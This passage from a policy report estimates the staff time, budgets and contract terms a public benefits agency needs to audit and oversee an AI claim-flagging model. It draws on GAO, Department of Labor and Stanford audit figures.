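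Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Department of Agriculture, said in October that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He was talking about AI agents in general, whereas OMB requires human oversight only for high-impact uses. He proposed giving agents minimal privileges and continuously monitoring networks and tools. Such monitoring could reveal an agent opening files it should not, but would not show whether a benefit decision was right.

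## Staff, budgets and contracts for oversight in public agencies

Overseeing an AI system costs money for as long as an agency uses it. Most of that money pays people to review cases, so the total depends mainly on how long each review takes. The fictional benefits agency would need about 2.3 full-time employees if each review took half an hour, and about 26 if each took as long as US states spend auditing an unemployment claim.

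### One-off and recurring costs

Before launch, the agency might spend about 1,600 hours on work it does only once: 500 setting up and testing the logs, 545 auditing 1,090 claims for a baseline, 200 writing instructions and training reviewers, 200 negotiating contract terms and acceptance tests, and 150 on a hazard analysis.

The rest of the work recurs while the system runs. Staff have to label a sample of claims, analyze the results, read whole case files, investigate alerts, retrain the model, revalidate it (test the new version before release) and maintain the logs. They also have to maintain the monitors because, as Naveed and colleagues point out, a threshold or alert rule may no longer represent acceptable behavior after the data or a policy changes.

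Organizations tend to plan better for launching an AI tool than for the years after. *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) reports that nearly all US health systems now have a committee and a validation study for new AI tools, but that it is much less clear who checks a tool 18 months later.

Government budgets can also leave out the cost of supporting an AI system after deployment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). GAO also interviewed officials at those agencies and the Department of Commerce. Officials from Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure for the Army, said that planning for five years of development followed by operations and maintenance does not reflect the realities of AI.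 They also said that buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the infrastructure that supports it afterwards.

### A budget for the benefits agency

The table estimates the recurring work for the fictional agency, which receives 10,000 claims a month.

| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | 1,090 claims a quarter, 30 minutes each | 2,180 |
| Second reviews | 600 of the audited claims, 30 minutes each | 300 |
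| Reading files and complaints | Each month, 40 files at 20 minutes and 50 complaints at 15 minutes | 310 |
| Investigating alerts | Six alerts, 40 hours each | 240 |
| Analysis | 48 hours a quarter | 192 |
| Retraining and revalidation | Once a year | 300 |
| Logs and data feeds | Four hours a week | 208 |
| Coordination, reports and training | 80 hours a quarter | 320 |
| Total | | 4,050 |

At 1,800 working hours a year per employee, this is 2.25 full-time equivalents (FTE), including 1.2 for the random audit. Over five years, recurring work would make up 93% of all hours, including those before launch. The random audit is large enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. The figure for analysis time comes from an audit at Stanford. Most of the other figures are guesses, which a real agency should replace with its own.

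The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the other tasks as they were.

| Change | Total FTE |
|---|---|
| Audit 700 unflagged claims a quarter and reuse caseworkers' reviews of flagged ones | 1.8 |
| Audit 250 claims a month and track the results on a CUSUM chart | 1.9 |
| Double every task except the random audit | 3.3 |
| Measure four equal subgroups as precisely as the whole caseload | 5.9 |
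| Spend two hours on each audited claim | 5.9 |
| Spend 10.2 hours on each audited claim | 25.7 |

Measuring the four subgroups raises the staff needed for the audit alone from 1.2 full-time equivalents to 4.8. The length of a review affects staffing most because it can vary widely. Doubling the time for all other tasks adds only about one employee.

Published estimates can look much lower. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework that adapts US guidance on AI risk to Canadian rules, suggests 300 to 600 hours a year for monitoring, reassessments, regulatory tracking, updates and training. Even 600 hours would cover little more than a quarter of the fictional agency's random audit. The framework also suggests the equivalent of 1.0 to 1.9 full-time staff for the technical setup, including data scientists, security specialists and testers.

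### How long it takes to review a case

US states audit their unemployment benefits by drawing weekly random samples of paid and denied claims, and independent investigators check whether each decision was right. According to the Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program* (2024), an investigator spends an average of 6.63 hours on a paid claim. Coding, checking and reporting the result take another 3.56 hours, for a total of 10.2 hours. The department's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Accuracy Measurement Program Information Collection Renewal* (2026) gives the same total.

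These audits take so long because investigators contact the claimant, former employers and places where the claimant looked for work. States must complete 70% of paid-claim audits within 60 days and 95% within 90, so some results of a quarterly audit would arrive almost a quarter late.

An average state audits 907 cases a year, fewer than the fictional agency audits in one quarter. But state staff spend about 396,000 hours a year on the program, worth $23.0 million at $58.13 an hour, or about $443,000 per state. The Department of Labor puts the total at 618,085 hours when it includes the time of claimants, employers and others outside the agency, who account for over a third of it.

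A half-hour review of the file would take much less time, but it could miss a job that only an employer would reveal. As a compromise, the agency could review the file for every audited claim and fully investigate a random tenth of them. It could then use the full investigations to correct the estimate from the file reviews, just as human grades can correct a language model that acts as a judge. The 436 full investigations a year would take about 4,450 hours and raise the total from 2.25 FTE to 4.7.

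Some labels take only a minute or two to produce. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) recorded the time they spent auditing two models at Stanford that predict which patients will die within a year. Instead of waiting to see which patients died, they asked clinicians whether a given patient's death within one or two years would surprise them.

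This audit took 344 hours across three clinical settings, which took 145, 88 and 111 hours. Scientific American reported that it took 115 hours over eight to ten months, but 115 hours is the average per setting. Analysis took the most time, an average of 48 hours per setting. In the two settings where the team had to ask busy colleagues for labels, it spent 95 hours contacting them and organizing a reward of chocolates. Answering the questions and recording the answers took only 19 hours.

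Lu and colleagues estimate that repeating the audit would take about 75 hours per setting, because they would not have to write the code and presentations again. The audit also found that, among hospitalized cancer patients recorded as Hispanic and of "Other" race, one model flagged only two of the 22 whom doctors considered likely to die.

However, the quick label is much less reliable than a death record. Lu and colleagues cite a review of 16 studies in which the doctors' answers identified from 12% to 93% of the patients who died. An agency that uses a quick label should check it against full investigations before relying on the result.

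### The roles and the knowledge they need

The fictional agency needs people in five roles, though one person can fill more than one of them:

- A program lead knows the benefit rules, decides which failures matter most and can suspend the model.
- Reviewers audit claims and read files and complaints. They should be experienced caseworkers who did not make the original decisions.
- A data scientist draws the samples, sets the alert thresholds, analyzes the results and retrains the model.
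- An IT specialist maintains the logs and data feeds.
- A contract manager makes sure that the vendor keeps its promises.

About three-quarters of the budgeted hours go to work that requires knowledge of the benefits program rather than statistics, including the audit, second reviews, files and complaints, and coordination. Analysis, retraining and logging take 700 hours, less than half of one full-time job. Investigating alerts requires both kinds of knowledge, since the cause could be a new benefit rule or a broken data feed.

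The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US nonprofit, describes health care organizations that divide the work similarly, making a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. In a radiology example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the oversight group has the authority to restrict or suspend the system and to require retraining, so reviewers don't have to report a problem and wait for others to act.

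The specialist work takes relatively few hours, but agencies have trouble finding people to do it. Officials at all five agencies told GAO that they had limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. At Veterans Affairs (VA), staff buying a system to help assess benefit claims struggled to set criteria for comparing bids. At the federal cybersecurity agency, a shortage of data scientists and security experts delayed the purchase of a tool that detects unusual network activity.

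Agencies compete with regulators for the same people. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the European Union and its member states are building AI oversight bodies at the same time, and that a German draft law proposed 100 full-time staff for the national authority. A benefits agency that needs a data scientist two days a week is in a weak position to hire against them.

Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops described similar difficulties, including trouble hiring experts and training existing staff. One participant warned that too little expertise could lead to "blind spots and overconfidence". Some said that organizations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that human review adds to that cost. Administrative rules can also slow the work. For example, a study of real use may wait months for approval. These are participants' opinions, and Rao and colleagues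 do not estimate the cost of monitoring.

### Comparing the cost with the savings

The savings depend on what the agency would do without the model. Its caseworkers find 800 errors a month in the 1,700 claims that the model flags. If they chose claims at random, they would have to review 8,000 a month to find as many. At half an hour per claim, the model saves 21 FTE, far more than the 2.25 FTE that oversight takes.

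A simple written rule would be a more realistic alternative. Suppose it finds 550 errors in 1,700 claims. To find 800, caseworkers would have to open about 2,470 claims a month, if the rule stayed equally precise. The model would then save about 9,300 reviews a year, or 2.6 FTE, and oversight would take up most of that time. With the larger audit for four subgroups, oversight would take more staff time than the model saved.

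The agency would need an audit even without the model, to find out what the written rule missed, so it would be unfair to count the whole audit as part of overseeing the model. States likewise audit unemployment decisions whether a person or a computer made them. If the agency would do the audit and second reviews anyway, overseeing the model adds at most 1,570 hours, or 0.9 FTE.

Small agencies find it harder to justify the cost, because the required size of a random sample depends very little on caseload. An agency with 1,000 claims a month would still need about 4,360 audit reviews a year, but its model would save only about 930 reviews.

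The agency could also use the model to find more errors with the same number of reviews. It would find 250 more a month than with the written rule, or 3,000 more a year. At the Department of Labor's rate of $58.13 an hour, oversight costs about $235,000 a year, or $78 per additional error. If each audit takes 10.2 hours, the cost rises to about $900 per additional error. These figures don't include the price of the model.

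Even if the model saves money, oversight may cost more than the losses it prevents. Suppose sensitivity falls to 70% once every two years, and without oversight the agency would take a year to notice. If oversight leads to a repair after four months, the agency finds 800 errors that it would have missed, or an average of 400 a year. Oversight then costs about $590 for each of these errors, which might be too much if a typical error costs the agency $200.

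This calculation counts only missed errors, so it leaves out the people a faulty system wrongly accuses and the cost of compensating them. Michigan refunded more than $20.8 million after its fraud system failed, enough to pay for the fictional agency's oversight for 88 years. Michigan's caseload was different, and oversight might not have prevented all of the harm, but preventing rare, expensive failures can still account for much of the benefit of oversight.

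### Testing and prices in federal purchases

Officials at all five agencies told GAO they found it hard to decide how to test AI before and after awarding a contract. Officials at NIST, which is part of Commerce, said that no well-defined universal tests exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. Several agencies stressed that testing needs to continue because performance can deteriorate.

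The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government, runs a platform called USAi that gives agencies access to several language models. Its staff run the same tests on the models over time. They told GAO they need the results to judge whether a new version is worth its price, which is often much higher.

High prices can keep an agency from using a system at all. Army officials described proposals to license targeting software for a new combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year. Licenses for the whole fleet would have cost more than $500 million a year, and the Army rejected the offer.

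GSA chose to pay for USAi by usage because it doesn't expect most employees to use it much. An agency that pays this way also has to budget for its tests. If the fictional agency paid $0.10 for each claim it scored, running 1,090 old claims through the system every month would cost about $1,300 a year. For an AI agent that costs $5 per case, the same test would cost about $65,000 a year.

GAO chose the 13 purchases it reviewed to cover a range of AI systems and contracts, so its findings do not show how common these problems are across the government. Still, even experienced buyers in the review had trouble estimating what an AI system would cost to run.

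### Contract terms for logs, tests, updates and exit

An agency that buys a system needs the vendor's cooperation to oversee it, and that cooperation is easiest to obtain before signing the contract. For example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a tool, since retired, to help communities plan for disasters. To meet their deadlines, officials used an existing contract, which limited the AI terms they could add, so they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

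The agency's contract should require a log that records, for every claim, the original data, the data after conversion, the model version, the score, the cut-off and the time. The agency needs this log to rerun old claims when performance declines, and it should have the right to keep and share the log. FEMA had not obtained the necessary data rights for another tool, which assessed damage from aerial images, so it could not share the results with federal and state partners.

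Test access means the agency can run its own cases through the version in use, whenever it wants and at an agreed price. OMB already requires this kind of regular evaluation in new federal contracts. The agency may also want access to the model's inner workings. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) notes that nearly all the methods it discusses for estimating how reliable a model's predictions are while it is running need the training data, the model's parameters or its intermediate outputs, which commercial products usually don't make available.

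The contract should also require notice before updates. If the agency needs a month to run both versions on audited claims and another to correct any problems, it could ask for 60 days' notice and the right to keep the old version during that time. Urgent security fixes need an exception. New features should stay off until the agency approves them, because vendors sometimes add AI the agency didn't request. For example, GSA bought software to track building maintenance and received a chatbot that was not in its requirements.

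Contracts need carefully chosen performance targets. Officials at Maven, a military program that analyzes images to identify possible targets, told GAO that their early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold vendors accountable. But a poorly chosen target can worsen performance. If the benefits agency paid a bonus for precision, the vendor could earn it by flagging only the most obvious cases and missing more errors. A target for sensitivity, measured by the agency's own audit, would discourage this.

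Exit terms should give the agency its data, logs and outcome labels in a format that another system can use. They should also require the vendor to keep the service running while the agency moves to a replacement. A contract can't guarantee continued service if the vendor goes bankrupt. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends a plan for removing a system safely if it keeps failing or if technical support ends. For the benefits agency, this could mean keeping the written rule ready for use.

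Vendors may charge more for these terms, and a small agency has little power to insist on them. Officials told GAO that a set of tested contract clauses from other agencies would help.

### Shared teams, automated monitors and vendors

A shared team suits the specialist work. The fictional agency needs about 700 hours a year for analysis, retraining and logs, too few for a full-time specialist. Three similar agencies together need about 2,100 hours, enough to employ a specialist full-time. But sharing does little to reduce the hours spent on the audit and second reviews, which are 61% of the total, because each agency needs reviewers who know its own rules.

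Agencies could share more of the work of overseeing language models, because many use the same models for similar tasks. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes that health care organizations monitor capabilities that many uses have in common, instead of monitoring each use separately. They would need standard logs and documentation but would not have to share data or models. For example, a team shared by several agencies could test how accurately a model summarizes letters. Each agency would still have to check whether the summaries include the facts that matter under its own rules.

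Agencies can also share what they learn from AI purchases, but the four that GAO examined did not systematically record these lessons. FEMA staff noticed that the damage-assessment model did not reliably distinguish between types of dwelling. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, so other FEMA staff using the same contract might not have known about it. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting such lessons.

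Automated monitors make frequent checks cheap, but staff must investigate the alerts. If the agency tested 100 inputs a day at the 1% significance level, it would receive about 365 false alarms a year. At one hour each, investigating them would exceed the 240 hours budgeted for all alerts. Automation also cannot replace the audit unless it can find the right answer to a claim without a person. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asked in Scientific American how many more people hospitals would need if they used AI to monitor AI.

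In some respects, a vendor can monitor its own system more easily than an agency can. It knows how the model works and can notice a fault that affects several customers. But it usually can't see what caseworkers find when they open a claim or what the agency writes to claimants, and it may lose business by reporting a fault. One participant in NIST's workshops saw no incentive to build monitoring unless customers were willing to pay for it.

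A reasonable division of work is for the vendor to monitor its servers, software and model versions, and for the agency to measure the quality of decisions. The agency should also choose the audit sample and keep the results, so that it can change vendors without losing its baseline.

### The risk of spending too much on oversight

Shah also asked whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. The same concern applies to public agencies, where money spent on oversight could otherwise pay for caseworkers. If the fictional agency used 25.7 FTE to oversee a model that saved 2.6 FTE, it would do better to use the written rule and hire more people to open claims.

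Strict oversight of AI but not of human decisions can also push agencies towards a worse process that nobody measures. Amsterdam returned to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased, and Michigan reversed nearly half of the rechecked fraud findings that involved staff.

Errors in benefit payments can be expensive whatever their cause. The American Public Human Services Association (APHSA) reports that payment errors in SNAP, the US food assistance program, may require 36 states to pay part of benefit costs from fiscal year 2028. In its survey of 39 states, four said they might have to pause or leave the program if they could not absorb the expense. States are responding with staff training, automation and quality control. These figures do not show whether AI would do better than caseworkers, but a state that rejected a useful model to avoid the cost of oversight could lose far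 more in payment errors than it saved.

The fairest test is to audit claims handled with and without the model in the same way. The agency could process a randomly chosen group of claims without the model, and reviewers could check claims from both groups without knowing which were which. The agency could then compare the mistakes made in each process, along with the cost of oversight.

### Choices when money is short

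An agency that cannot afford full oversight can limit what it uses the system for. If it used the model for only one of its four subgroups, the audit would take 1.2 FTE instead of the 4.8 needed to audit all four separately. It could also give the model a less important job, such as setting the order in which caseworkers review claims when every claim will be reviewed anyway. A missed decline would then cause delays but would not let faulty claims through unchecked. The agency might accept an audit that detects only a fall in sensitivity as large as 80% to 60%, which needs about 290 claims a quarter instead of 1,090.

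A simpler model, such as a points system with five inputs, has fewer data feeds that can break. Caseworkers can also see why it flagged a claim, so they may find a fault without a data scientist. But the agency would still have to audit it. Michigan's practice of averaging wages was simple, yet it contributed to thousands of unsupported fraud findings.

Permission to use a system could also have an expiry date. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* suggests that if nobody can monitor a system that changes as it learns, regulators could license it for a short period and then require revalidation. For the benefits agency, a yearly audit of 1,090 claims would take 545 hours, or 0.3 FTE. A fault that began just after the audit could continue for almost a year, so permission should also expire when the law, the application form or the vendor's model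 changes.

The agency can also decide not to deploy the system. VA tested SoKat, which searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, and retired it in January 2023 before putting it into production. Officials had concluded that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. They told GAO that they had not documented what they learned, although VA was buying several other AI systems for suicide prevention.
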